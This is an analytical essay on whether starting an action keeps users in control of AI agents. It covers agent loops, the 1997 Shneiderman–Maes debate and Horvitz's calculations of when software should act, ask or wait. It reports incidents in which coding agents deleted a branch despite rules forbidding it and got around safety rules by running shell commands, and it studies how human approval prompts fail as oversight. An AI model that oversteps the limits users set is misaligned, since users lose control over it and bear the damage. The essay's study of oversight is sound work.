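# Whether user-initiated interaction preserves meaningful control over AI agents

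## What it means for a user to start an action, and how control is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by editing files, sending messages or buying things. Interaction is user-initiated when software acts only after an explicit act by the user, such as a click, a typed command or an approval. Some designers treat this as a safeguard, reasoning that a person stays in control if nothing happens until they ask for it. The reasoning is convincing for a simple text editor, where one command produces one change. But an agent can respond to one request with many actions that the user never named. Whether the user still has control then depends on what counts as starting an action and on what control means.

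### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer, handles a request. A program around the model combines the request with general instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the agent's working folder, then sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, when, Bolin writes, "control returns to the user".

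A turn covers everything between the user's request and the agent's closing message, and it can contain hundreds of tool calls. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is usually the code it has written or changed on the machine, so by the time the user reads "I added the file", the change has already been made. Each call can depend on the result of the previous one, so there may be no complete list of actions when the user presses Enter.

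### Three readings of one request

Suppose a user wants to "move Thursday's meeting to Friday and tell everyone", and four colleagues are on the guest list. Tools for this kind of job exist. Google's *MCP Reference*, for example, documents a server that developers can use to connect language models to Google Calendar. The job might take eight actions: finding the meeting, opening its guest list, checking when the guests are free on Friday, changing the event, and sending four messages.

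"Every action starts with the user" could mean that the user performs each action, as in direct manipulation interfaces, where people act on visible objects in small, reversible steps. It could also mean that the user approves each action, with the agent pausing at a permission prompt until the user allows or refuses it. Or it could mean only that the user starts the task.

| Reading | User's acts | Agent's acts | Last chance to prevent the first message |
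|---|---|---|---|
| User performs each action | 8 | 0 | Before pressing "send" |
| User approves each action | 9 (1 request, 8 approvals) | 8 | At the prompt for that message |
| User only starts the task | 1 | 8 | Before making the request, unless the user watches and interrupts |

Approving everything takes one more act than doing the job by hand, though clicking "allow" takes less effort than writing a message. If the agent needed approval only before making changes and could look things up freely, the number of acts would fall to six.

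The definition of user-initiated interaction is broad enough to fit all three readings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, then sets out five roles the user might have: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Both an operator and an observer start the task, but an operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while an observer can read the activity logs and has no control except an emergency off-switch. The user here need not be a person, either. A chatbot that passes a health question to a specialised medical agent becomes that agent's user, which puts the human who asked one step further from the medical agent.

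Some arrangements are hard to call user-initiated even if the user only has to start the task. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, sorts agent loops by what triggers them. Some begin with a prompt. Others begin at a set interval or when an event occurs, "with no human in real time". In one example, an hourly check of a feedback channel leads agents to fix whatever bugs people have reported. Somebody typed that instruction once, perhaps weeks before a given fix, so calling the fix user-initiated tells us very little about whether the user had any control over it.

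### Conditions of control

A user has meaningful control over an agent when they can predict what an action will lead to, can refuse or stop it in time, and get outcomes that match their wishes. Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

Prediction is the easiest to test. An evaluator can ask the user before the run what the agent will do, then compare the answer with the log. In the meeting example, "everyone" might mean the four guests or the whole department, and Thursday might hold two meetings. A user who cannot tell which interpretation the agent will follow has started an action without knowing what it is. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call the relevant knowledge "epistemic access". In their account, the person needs to know enough about the system, the risk and the possible interventions to do the job,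 but this knowledge need not be perfect.

Refusing or stopping requires what the same authors call causal power, and they warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, found a clear case among 30 episodes reconstructed from public reports about coding agents. A developer had written rules forbidding Google's Gemini CLI to delete branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. The tool listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice.

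When a user can stop an action matters as much as whether they can stop it. None of Yan's 30 reports described anyone noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 the person noticed only after damage had occurred. Yan chose well-documented failures, so these counts do not show how common such failures are, and people who catch an action beforehand have less reason to file a report. The cases do show that a stop can come too late to help much. If the user halts the meeting agent after its second message, the event has already moved and only two of the four colleagues know. Sterz and colleagues add that control also depends on the supervisor's attention, since someone whose job is so dull that their mind wanders may not use a working stop button.

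The condition on outcomes comes closest to the definition of control proposed in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which is the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook, and so stays hungry. By the same logic, a user who can veto every step but never gets the meeting moved is not in control. The paper also argues that control comes at different levels and is relative to whoever has it. The organiser may keep control of the date but lose control of the content of the messages, and a guest may control neither.

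Sterz and colleagues judge oversight by how well it reduces risk, so an overseer who prevents every harm does well by their standard. Chin and colleagues require more than prevention. A measure of control over agents needs to include both risk reduction and what Chin and colleagues require beyond it.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical account with two necessary conditions. One, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. They describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies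 but was relying on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An agent that moves a meeting to Friday at ten fails in a similar way if it would have picked the same time even with the main speaker on leave.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think responsibility lies with the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets the condition, because no one person understands both things. An agent's vendor and its user could easily end up in the same position.

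On this account, a human act at each step is neither sufficient nor necessary for meaningful control. It is not sufficient because the act may amount to "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", a phrase Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Horowitz and Scharre. Scholars of autonomous weapons disagreed about whether it is necessary. Asaro held that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, while Roorda held that proper planning beforehand could be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but doubt that commanders understand these machines well enough for current procedures to secure it. People disagree in much the same way about whether users should approve every action of an AI agent or may start it and leave it to work.

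The account does not ensure that users have control, because a system can satisfy the tracking condition by following the reasons of a designer or a legislator. An agent that obeyed its vendor's policy against its user's wishes might therefore count as under meaningful human control, even though the user did not control it.

### Measuring control

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, shows how to put numbers on this. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through the same day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of them. The other 7 were overreach, meaning actions that go beyond what the user's request authorised, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan then calculated two shares:

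- Blocking rate = overreach actions blocked ÷ all overreach actions
- Completion rate = required actions carried out ÷ all required actions

Neither number means much alone. Someone who refuses every action blocks 7 out of 7 and completes 0 out of 11, while someone who allows every action blocks 0 out of 7 and completes 11 out of 11. A person who refuses a share *p* of all actions at random will, on average, block *p* of the overreach and complete 1 − *p* of the required work. These two rates add up to 1 for any *p*, so only a sum reliably above 1 is evidence that the decisions separate good actions from bad ones.

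In Yan's experiment, participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of overreach actions and completed 94.1% of the required work. These rates sum to about 1.54, so participants were clearly not clicking at random, but about four in ten overreach actions still went through. Yan reports the two rates separately, which seems right because deleting a file by mistake and sending a reminder late do different amounts of harm.

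A blocking rate is harder to interpret without the rate at which people refuse harmless commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their permission prompts. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, which is a poor result for anyone relying on human review. But the announcement doesn't report how often the same testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear how much better they did than random clicking.

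Yan judged whether an action was unwanted by the assigned task, not by the participant's own preferences. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not asked for. Quite possibly many of them thought the call was useful. Only 7 allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. Counting both as failures is fair as a measure of whether the agent stayed within its instructions, but rather harsh as a measure of whether people got what they wanted. Nobody's real money or data was at risk, which may have made participants more relaxed than they would be at home.

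Control also takes time and attention. Yan counts both the permission prompts and the total time a person spends on decisions, including any time spent setting up rules beforehand. If setup time were left out, a design that moved decisions to the start of the day would seem to take less time than it does.

### Felt control and calibrated trust

The two rates measure effective control, which is how often a person stops unwanted actions and lets wanted ones through. Perceived control is how much control the person reports feeling, and it can differ from effective control. In Yan's experiment, one group set standing rules, which are permissions fixed in advance for a class of actions. That group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action. Yet participants in every group reported high control, and their ratings did not differ reliably between groups.

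*Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) compared a Plan Mode and an Act Mode for spreadsheet agents. Participants almost never used Plan Mode's interface features, and the two modes produced similar outputs overall, but people said the features gave them a sense of control. The researchers regard this feeling as a benefit in its own right, and it may be one, as long as nobody mistakes it for protection.

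Conversely, users can be satisfied with a result without feeling that they controlled it. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), a survey of 153 chatbot users, satisfaction averaged 4.22 and perceived control 3.33, and the two were only moderately correlated (0.32).

Users therefore need a feeling that matches the facts, which is known as calibrated trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and calibration as the match between that trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and can lead to misuse. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned. Distrust falls short of the system's capabilities and can lead to disuse,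 as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

Calibration is how closely a user's trust matches the system's actual performance, so a trust score alone cannot show it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) therefore criticises the many studies that still measure trust with a single overall self-report. Trust can also be right about one function and wrong about another. If an agent handles dates well and recipients badly, a calibrated user accepts its calendar changes but checks the recipients of its emails.

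The same goes for trust in the safeguards. In 17 of the 30 episodes in Yan's study of coding agents, people relied on a control that worked as built, but they could not see what it covered. One person had put safety rules in a project subfolder, as the Claude Code documentation allowed, but the agent loaded those rules only if it opened a file with one particular tool. It made its changes by running shell commands instead, so the rules had no effect, and a corrupted file was already in the backups by the time anyone noticed the damage.

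## The 1997 debate between direct manipulation and interface agents

People were arguing about whether users should start every action long before language models could use tools. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated the question at two conferences on user interfaces, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) prints excerpts. Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982. Maes argued for interface agents, programs that learned a user's habits and then acted or made suggestions on the user's behalf, sometimes unasked.

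### From visible objects to responsibility

Shneiderman argued for interfaces that show people the objects they care about and let them act in rapid, incremental and reversible steps. Because people see the effect of each step at once, they learn to predict what the next one will do. In his view, being able to predict this gives them control, and people who are in control are willing to take responsibility for what they do. He told the audience he expected responsibility to be the central issue of the debate.

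His main demonstration was FilmFinder, a program for choosing a film. It shows films as coloured dots, with the year of release along one axis and popularity along the other. The user drags a slider to remove films that are too long, or presses a button to keep only dramas, and the display updates within 100 milliseconds. Once fewer than 25 films remain, their titles appear. If the user drags the slider too far, dragging it back restores the films.

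In *Visual Information Seeking*, Ahlberg and Shneiderman contrast this with the film encyclopedias of the time, where people wrote a query, waited for a list, and wrote another query if they didn't like the results. FilmFinder's controls also limit one another. If the user picks Ingmar Bergman as director, the actor slider offers only actors who appeared in Bergman's films, so users can't ask for a combination that doesn't exist. They therefore see what is possible before they act and what happened afterwards.

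Users may also notice things they never thought to ask about. In the debate, Shneiderman showed a similar display of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by how long officials took to decide on a treatment plan. Some odd lines looked like a bug, but clicking on them revealed a group of young people from one county, all brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every such pattern.

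In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, published the same year, Shneiderman reduces direct manipulation to three principles: a continuous view of the relevant objects and actions, physical actions or labelled buttons instead of complex syntax, and rapid, incremental, reversible operations with visible effects. He does not specify in these principles who must start an action. He mentions this only among the benefits, where he writes that users gain confidence "because they are the initiators of action, they feel in control" and can predict the system's responses.

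He didn't insist that the user initiate each of the computer's actions separately, either. The paper recommends better tools for recording macros, which are sequences of commands that a user performs once and replays later, and it comments favorably on scheduling software that runs processes at regular intervals. One click on a macro might set off a hundred steps, but the user has specified those steps, and the paper recommends that designers provide ways to halt, resume and undo them.

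Shneiderman opposed software that inferred the user's intentions and changed its behaviour accordingly. For example, some designers had proposed menus that would change as users got faster, an idea later tested in studies of adaptive menus. He thought that even occasional surprises would do serious harm. Users would have to stop and work out what had happened, and they might not be able to predict the next change or restore the previous state. If the software asked them first, the question would itself interrupt their work.

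The evidence is stronger for the start of this chain than for its end. Shneiderman reports that people found information faster with FilmFinder and a similar program for finding homes than with queries in ordinary language, and that they liked using the two programs. He reports no measurement of whether they became more willing to take responsibility. In the debate, he also moved directly from "the feeling of being in control" to being responsible. That feeling is a weak basis for responsibility because perceived control did not track effective control in Yan's permission experiment.

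### Why Maes expected people to delegate

Maes made user initiation the defining feature of direct manipulation. "Nothing happens unless a person gives commands," she wrote in her position statement for *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997). Three years earlier, in a passage quoted in Brandeis University's lecture notes *Agents*, she had contrasted "user-initiated interaction" with a cooperative process in which people and software agents can both start communication. MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* said in 1995 that the almost one-to-one match between a user's clicks and the computer's tasks had become unwieldy.

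Maes argued that direct manipulation suited an earlier kind of computer. Twenty years before, files were where the user had put them, and nothing changed unless the user changed it. The World Wide Web was vast, unstructured and always changing, and she thought nobody could visualise it the way FilmFinder visualised films. Its users were also less expert and had more to keep track of. People delegate when they have too much to do, and she saw no other solution.

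She denied that this meant giving up all control. Even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she said, she still wouldn't want to fix it herself. She tells a mechanic which part needs fixing and doesn't know exactly how the mechanic will do it. She was happy to give up control over those details as long as the job turned out more or less satisfactory and saved her a lot of time.

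Her software example was Kasbah, an online marketplace where agents bought and sold things for their users. A seller might tell an agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9, and take up to two months, holding firm on the price until near the end. Chavez and Maes, in *Kasbah*, gave sellers a choice of linear, quadratic or cubic price curves. A cubic curve of the kind Maes described could be written as

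price = 12 − 3 × (t/T)³

where *t* is the time elapsed and *T* is the full two months. After one month the agent would still be asking about $11.63, against $10.50 on a straight line. The seller doesn't know who will buy the album or for exactly how much, but does know that the price will not fall below $9.

Kasbah supports Maes's claim better than the mechanic example does, because the seller's instructions put firm limits on the result. The agents could also do little besides negotiate. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes a version in which an agent could send another agent only two kinds of message, a question about its current price and an offer. Even an agent that negotiated badly could not delete the seller's files or contact their employer.

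An agent could still make a silly deal while staying well within its seller's limits. Chavez and Maes print the log of an agent selling an ace of spades with a lowest acceptable price of 50. It turned down an offer of 81 because its asking price was then 83, and 19 seconds later it sold the card to the same buyer for 79. The asking price had dropped to 79 by the next round, and the program offered the card at that price regardless of what the buyer had been willing to pay. People who tested the prototype complained about similar behaviour, although most knew how the agents worked. Knowing the rule did not mean they could foresee its effects in a market full of other agents.

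In October 1996, 171 visitors to an MIT symposium tried a simpler version with play money. They created 625 agents, and 510 made deals within six hours. Chavez and colleagues had simplified the agents because earlier testers seemed uneasy about delegating to something complex and hard to predict. That unease is close to what Shneiderman would have expected. The visitors stayed involved after creating their agents. On average they changed or deleted agents 6.5 times each, and some skipped talks to follow their agents' every move. Novelty probably explains some of that enthusiasm.

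Some visitors also bought more than they could pay for. Each buying agent had a maximum price but no information about how much money its owner had left, so several agents could stay within their own limits and together overspend the owner's budget. Some visitors lost control of their total spending even though they had kept control of each purchase in the sense Maes described.

### What each side conceded

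Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point. He accepted any amount of adaptation below the surface, provided that the surface stayed predictable. When someone saves a file, the computer determines where on the disk to store the pieces, but the user can always get the file back. Turning a car's ignition key sets off algorithms that adjust to the engine's temperature, but the driver only needs to know that the car will start.

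This is a useful test, and an AI agent that chooses its own actions has trouble passing it. In the meeting example, the user needs to predict which meeting the agent will move and who it will count as "everyone", because those decisions, unlike the choice of a spot on the disk, determine what the user's colleagues will receive.

Maes conceded more. She called agents a complement to direct manipulation and said people should always be able to bypass the agent and do the job themselves. She also said people "must never feel out of control" and must be able to understand what the agent does and what its limits are. Shneiderman said that her closing slide could have been his own. When someone in the audience asked whether the future would bring a "Shneider-Maes", neither objected much. Horvitz (1999) later looked for ways to combine the two approaches.

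When asked about cockpits and medical systems, Maes replied that she worked on problems where errors did little harm, such as an agent suggesting the wrong web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. Errors would also do little harm in Shneiderman's demonstrations, though he didn't say so. All three of his videos showed tools for looking things up: films, case histories of young offenders, and images of the human body. Dragging a slider in FilmFinder changes only what is on the screen, so it is easy to reverse. But sending an email by direct manipulation is no easier to reverse than sending one through an agent. The debate therefore offers little direct evidence about software that changes things outside the screen, where mistakes can do serious harm.

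### A photographer who started every action

An accident that Shneiderman described in a sidebar to the printed debate is the best test of how much control comes from starting an action. At the second conference, Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus cameras were a kind of agent. While the two were speaking, Alan Wexelblat took photographs with Shneiderman's camera, and almost all of them were unusable. The camera focused on a narrow area at the centre of the frame. Wexelblat didn't know that and pointed it at the stage, so it focused on a poster behind the speakers.

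Wexelblat pressed the shutter for every photograph, so the interaction was strictly user-initiated, and each press was a small step. But the camera gave him too little feedback about what it was focusing on, and by the time anyone saw the slides, the event was over. If he had seen the first blurred picture straight away, he could have aimed differently for the second, gaining control without initiating anything more.

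Maes suggested adding an agent to FilmFinder that would highlight films the user might like. The agent would act without the user asking for any particular highlight, but the user would see the highlights immediately and could ignore them, so they would lose little control over which film to watch.

Starting an action has some value of its own. Erickson, in *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, points out that undo works well in ordinary graphical interfaces because users start every action and can use it when they make a mistake. If the software acts without being asked, users may not notice the change for some time, and may not know what to undo or where to look. Erickson tells of a six-year-old girl at an Apple building where an energy-saving system turned the lights off. When someone turned them back on by hand, she demanded that her father make the computer turn them off again, and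 he told her it would in a few minutes.

| Case | Who starts it | Effect visible at once | Easy to reverse | What the person controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragging a FilmFinder slider | User | Yes | Yes | Which films remain |
| Taking a photo with the autofocus camera | User | No | No | When to take it, but not the focus |
| Highlighting films, as Maes proposed | Software | Yes | Yes | Which film to watch |
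| Switching off the office lights | Software | Yes | Yes | The light for now, but not the next switch-off |

People who start an action know when to look for an effect and have a first guess about its cause. This helps most when the effect is immediate, and much less when a request leads to hundreds of tool calls and the user finds a wrong file the next day.

The camera also complicates Shneiderman's argument about responsibility. In his 1997 paper, he complains that advocates of agents usually avoid the subject and rarely let users monitor what an agent is doing. Most operators accept responsibility for the computers they run, he writes, so designers of financial, medical and military systems give them detailed feedback. He added in the debate that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" encourages people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators cause.

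In 1995, Maes's *Scientific American* article *Intelligent Software* asked whether users should be responsible for what their agents do, but left the question open. By 1997, she thought they should. Because the user delegates the task and the agent runs on the user's behalf, she saw no reason to treat agents differently from other software. This view makes it easy to say who is responsible, but it allows people to be held responsible for things they could neither foresee nor stop.

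Shneiderman held that responsibility depends on control, so a person who lacks control should bear less responsibility. In the case of the blurred photographs, Wexelblat might take part of the blame as the direct user, Shneiderman took part for not explaining the camera, and the manufacturer perhaps deserved a share for a design that gave poor feedback. By the same reasoning, a company whose agent emails the wrong department cannot put all the blame on the user just because the user typed the request. This seems the better view, because designers would have little reason to show people what a button does if pressing it were enough to make someone fully responsible.

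### What survives in a typed request

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) treats today's commercial AI agents as a new version of the interface agents Maes defended. Its tests with real users found usability problems that hinder both delegation and oversight. FilmFinder combined four features: users started the action, saw the objects, took small steps and could reverse them. A typed request reliably keeps only the first of these features.

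Many people seem content with that for routine work. In *A Framework of User Experience Principles for Human-AI Agent Interaction* (2026), a study of workplace users, participants saw control as being "the initiator and guide" without having to manage every step. But 95% said a human must always confirm before an agent makes a critical business decision. Maes's mechanic would presumably also phone the owner before replacing the whole engine.

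Agent interfaces keep some of the visibility of direct manipulation. *Software as Content* (2026) argues that chat brings back the structure of the old command line, because users have to describe the change they want instead of acting on an object they can see. Someone who drags a meeting from Thursday to Friday can see whether there are two meetings on Thursday, while someone who types the request might not think to check. Many agents display their reasoning, plans and actions, a design pattern described in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025), and some let the user edit the plan before they begin. That helps, but a step such as "notify attendees" is still a description and doesn't show who the attendees are. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, recommends showing a draft of each outgoing message and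 a before-and-after comparison of each changed file, which would let users see the objects themselves.

The user usually takes a single large step, though the agent may still work in small ones. Giving people something to drag does not necessarily fix this. *When Direct Manipulation Becomes a Guess* (2026) describes a direct action as a promise, which a language model can weaken at every stage if it interprets what the user does. Suppose a user drags a meeting to Friday and the model infers that it should email the guests about the change. The gesture looks like direct manipulation, but the user can no longer predict its effect from what is on the screen.

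Some actions are easier to reverse than others. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context (the information it has built up during a task) from the changes it has made in the world. A program can always cut the context back to an earlier point. If it did so after the agent had messaged four colleagues about the new date, the model would continue with no record of the messages, but they would still be in the colleagues' inboxes.

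Users can't easily tell in advance which actions they will be able to undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 tools that AI agents can use through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to other software. They compared their ratings with the tools' own annotations for 481 of these and found disagreements for 118, about a quarter. Their ratings are drafts, so the annotations may be right in some of those cases. In experiments with files and databases, they also found that recovery depended on whether the software had saved the earlier state and on what had changed since. Moving the meeting back to Thursday might become impossible within an hour if someone else books the room.

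An undo button in the chat window would not solve this. As *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out, an operation can be undone only if its designers made it preserve whatever is needed to reverse it. A calendar that keeps old versions of an event allows undo, and so does a mail program that holds each message for a minute before sending. Whether the user can undo an action therefore depends largely on which tools the agent has when the user presses Enter.

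## Calculating when software should act, ask or wait

Two years after Shneiderman and Maes debated who should start an action, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research turned the question into a calculation in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the system may start the next step. Horvitz's software estimates how likely it is that the user wants something done, then compares doing it, asking about it and leaving the user alone. An AI agent can make the same comparison at every step of a task. The calculation can also be used to estimate what users lose under a rule that software may never act first.

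### LookOut and the twelve principles

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an assistant that ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule an appointment. The estimate came from a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If LookOut acted, it looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment, which the user could edit and save.

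In manual mode, LookOut acted only when the user clicked its icon. Users could set the icon to show a red check mark whenever LookOut would have acted in an automated mode, and hovering over the icon displayed a summary of the intended action. Someone could watch the check mark for a week to see how often LookOut was right before letting it act by itself.

In the basic automated mode, LookOut opened and filled in Outlook windows without a click. It could also appear as an animated character that spoke and listened. If LookOut's estimate was high, the character announced that it had prepared an appointment. If the estimate was lower, the character asked first, and the user could reply "sure" or "go away".

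Five of Horvitz's twelve principles concern whether and when software should step in. Automating a job should be more useful than doing it by hand. Designers should also consider uncertainty about the user's goals, the user's attention, the benefits and drawbacks of acting, and whether a short dialog could settle an important doubt.

Four more principles limit the trouble caused by wrong guesses. Users should be able to start or stop the service easily, reject an offer with little effort, and refine whatever the software produces. Software that is unsure should do less, but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify a day, for example, it showed the whole week. Under the remaining principles, software should behave courteously, remember recent interactions and keep learning. LookOut kept learning by noting which messages led the user to open the calendar soon afterwards.

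Even in its automated modes, LookOut only opened a window and drafted an appointment, which the user still had to save. A wrong guess therefore caused only brief annoyance. Horvitz does not report how often LookOut guessed right or how much time it saved, so the lasting contribution is the reasoning behind the system.

### When acting beats waiting

Suppose a colleague writes to suggest lunch on Thursday. LookOut can open a draft appointment or do nothing, and the user either wants to schedule the lunch or doesn't. Horvitz gives each of the four outcomes a utility, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the outcome is for the user. The numbers below and the thresholds calculated from them are illustrative.

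| | User has the goal | User does not have the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts | 1 | 0.2 |
| Software waits | 0.4 | 1 |

Waiting is worth 0.4 when the user wants the appointment because they can still make it by hand. If *p* is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utilities are:

- Acting: *p* × u(act, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, no goal)
- Waiting: *p* × u(wait, goal) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, no goal)

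Acting is better when the first sum is larger. Rearranging the terms gives

*p* × [u(act, goal) − u(wait, goal)] > (1 − *p*) × [u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal)]

The left side is the expected benefit of wanted help, and the right side is the expected harm of an unwanted action. Solving for *p*, acting beats waiting when

*p* > [u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] / {[u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal)] + [u(act, goal) − u(wait, goal)]}

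With the numbers in the table, the harm is 0.8 and the benefit is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57.

The threshold depends on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window is more annoying, and lowering its utility from 0.2 to 0 raises the threshold to about 0.63. If the user is in a hurry, missing a chance to help is worse, and lowering u(wait, goal) from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces the threshold to about 0.47.

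Timing matters too. Horvitz recorded how long people read a message before calling up the scheduling service, and found that they spent longer on longer messages, up to a point. LookOut therefore delayed its offers according to message length. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should ask for clarification, cites later experimental evidence that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do their task.

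### Asking first

Horvitz then added the option of asking. Suppose the right outcome is worth 1, the user always answers correctly, and the time and attention a question takes reduce the value by 0.15. Asking is then worth 0.85 whether or not the user has the goal.

| Probability of the goal | Wait | Ask | Act | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.28 | Wait |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.52 | Ask |
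| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.76 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.92 | Act |

Waiting is worth 1 − 0.6*p*, which is less than the 0.85 value of asking when *p* exceeds 0.25. Acting is worth 0.2 + 0.8*p*, which is more than 0.85 when *p* exceeds about 0.81. The software should therefore wait when *p* is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.81, and act when it is above 0.81. This range for asking replaces the single threshold of 0.57, because a question helps most near that value, where acting and waiting are worth almost the same.

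### The price of never acting first

Under a strict user-initiation rule, software never acts unasked, whatever *p* is, which is equivalent to a threshold of 1 in the formula. The threshold reaches 1 only if wanted help is no better than waiting or unwanted action is infinitely bad, and neither is plausible for a draft appointment. When *p* is 0.95, waiting is worth 0.43 and acting is worth 0.96, so the rule gives up more than half of the available value. When *p* is 0.1, the rule loses nothing because waiting is the best option anyway.

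One good reason to still want such a rule is that the estimate of *p* may be wrong. If LookOut puts the probability at 0.9 but users want an appointment only half the time, the calculation favors acting, even though acting is really worth 0.6 and waiting 0.7.

Predictability is another reason. A user can easily remember that nothing happens without a click, but can't see whether *p* has just passed 0.57, and the threshold may have moved because the software estimates that they are busy. Shneiderman objected to adaptive interfaces for the same reason. A designer could lower the utility of acting to account for this unpredictability, though it's hard to say by how much.

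Even if someone very probably wants a new laptop, that does not authorise an agent to buy one. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao et al., 2026), a survey of software that offers help unasked, therefore treats authorisation as a hard constraint instead of one more factor to weigh. In its model, an agent keeps a ledger of what the user has permitted, for what purpose and until when. Only a verified act of consent, a change of scope or a withdrawal can alter the ledger. If a user keeps accepting an agent's suggestions, the agent may revise its estimate of what they want, but it gains no new permissions. Within the limits of the ledger, the agent then chooses whether to stay silent, ask, assist (with a draft, for example) or act.

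This seems a better way to divide the work than using a calculation alone or a rule about who goes first alone. It also fits AI agents, where the user's opening request settles much less than it seems to. In the meeting example, given the request, the user almost certainly wants the meeting moved, but the probability that "everyone" means the whole department might be only 0.3. With the utilities above, the agent should ask before it writes to the department, even though the user started the task.

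### When users give the wrong answer

The value of 0.85 for asking assumes that the user reads the question and answers correctly. Suppose instead that users approve an unwanted action with probability *q*. A mistaken approval leads to the unwanted action, worth 0.2, and the user has also spent 0.15 on the question. When the goal is absent, asking is therefore worth

(1 − *q*) × 0.85 + *q* × (0.2 − 0.15) = 0.85 − 0.8*q*

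If the goal is present, asking is still worth 0.85, provided users never refuse what they want. (They sometimes do, so this assumption flatters asking.) As *q* rises, the range in which asking is the best option narrows from both sides:

| Chance of approving an unwanted action | Wait | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.81 | Above 0.81 |
| 0.25 | Below 0.44 | 0.44 to 0.75 | Above 0.75 |
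| 0.5 | Below 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.63 | Above 0.63 |
| Over 0.56 | Below 0.57 | Never | Above 0.57 |

When *q* is above about 0.56, asking is never the best of the three options. It can still be better than acting if *p* is low, but waiting is better still. Above about 0.81, asking is never better than acting, even if the user certainly doesn't want the action. The question always causes a loss of 0.15, and it prevents a loss of 0.8 only if the user refuses. If such a user refuses less than 19% of the time, the question causes more loss on average than it prevents.

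Such rates are plausible, since the share of Anthropic's paid testers who approved a dangerous command implies a *q* of about 0.86. A dangerous command would do more harm than an unwanted calendar window, but greater harm makes both asking and waiting better relative to acting. With a penalty of 0.15 for asking and a value of 0.6 for help, asking can't be the best option at a *q* of 0.86, however large the harm is. If people approve almost anything, a designer does better to leave the dangerous step for them to do by hand. That would change if the help were worth much more or if a better prompt made people read it.

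The calculation also treats *q* as fixed, but asking can raise it. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every question uses up some of a reviewer's attention and pushes them towards approving without thought. The paper also argues that referring more actions to a human can make a safeguard less safe, and that the safest policy is to ask about fewer than all actions. Software that calculates the value of each question separately will miss this effect and ask too often.

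### Who sets the utilities

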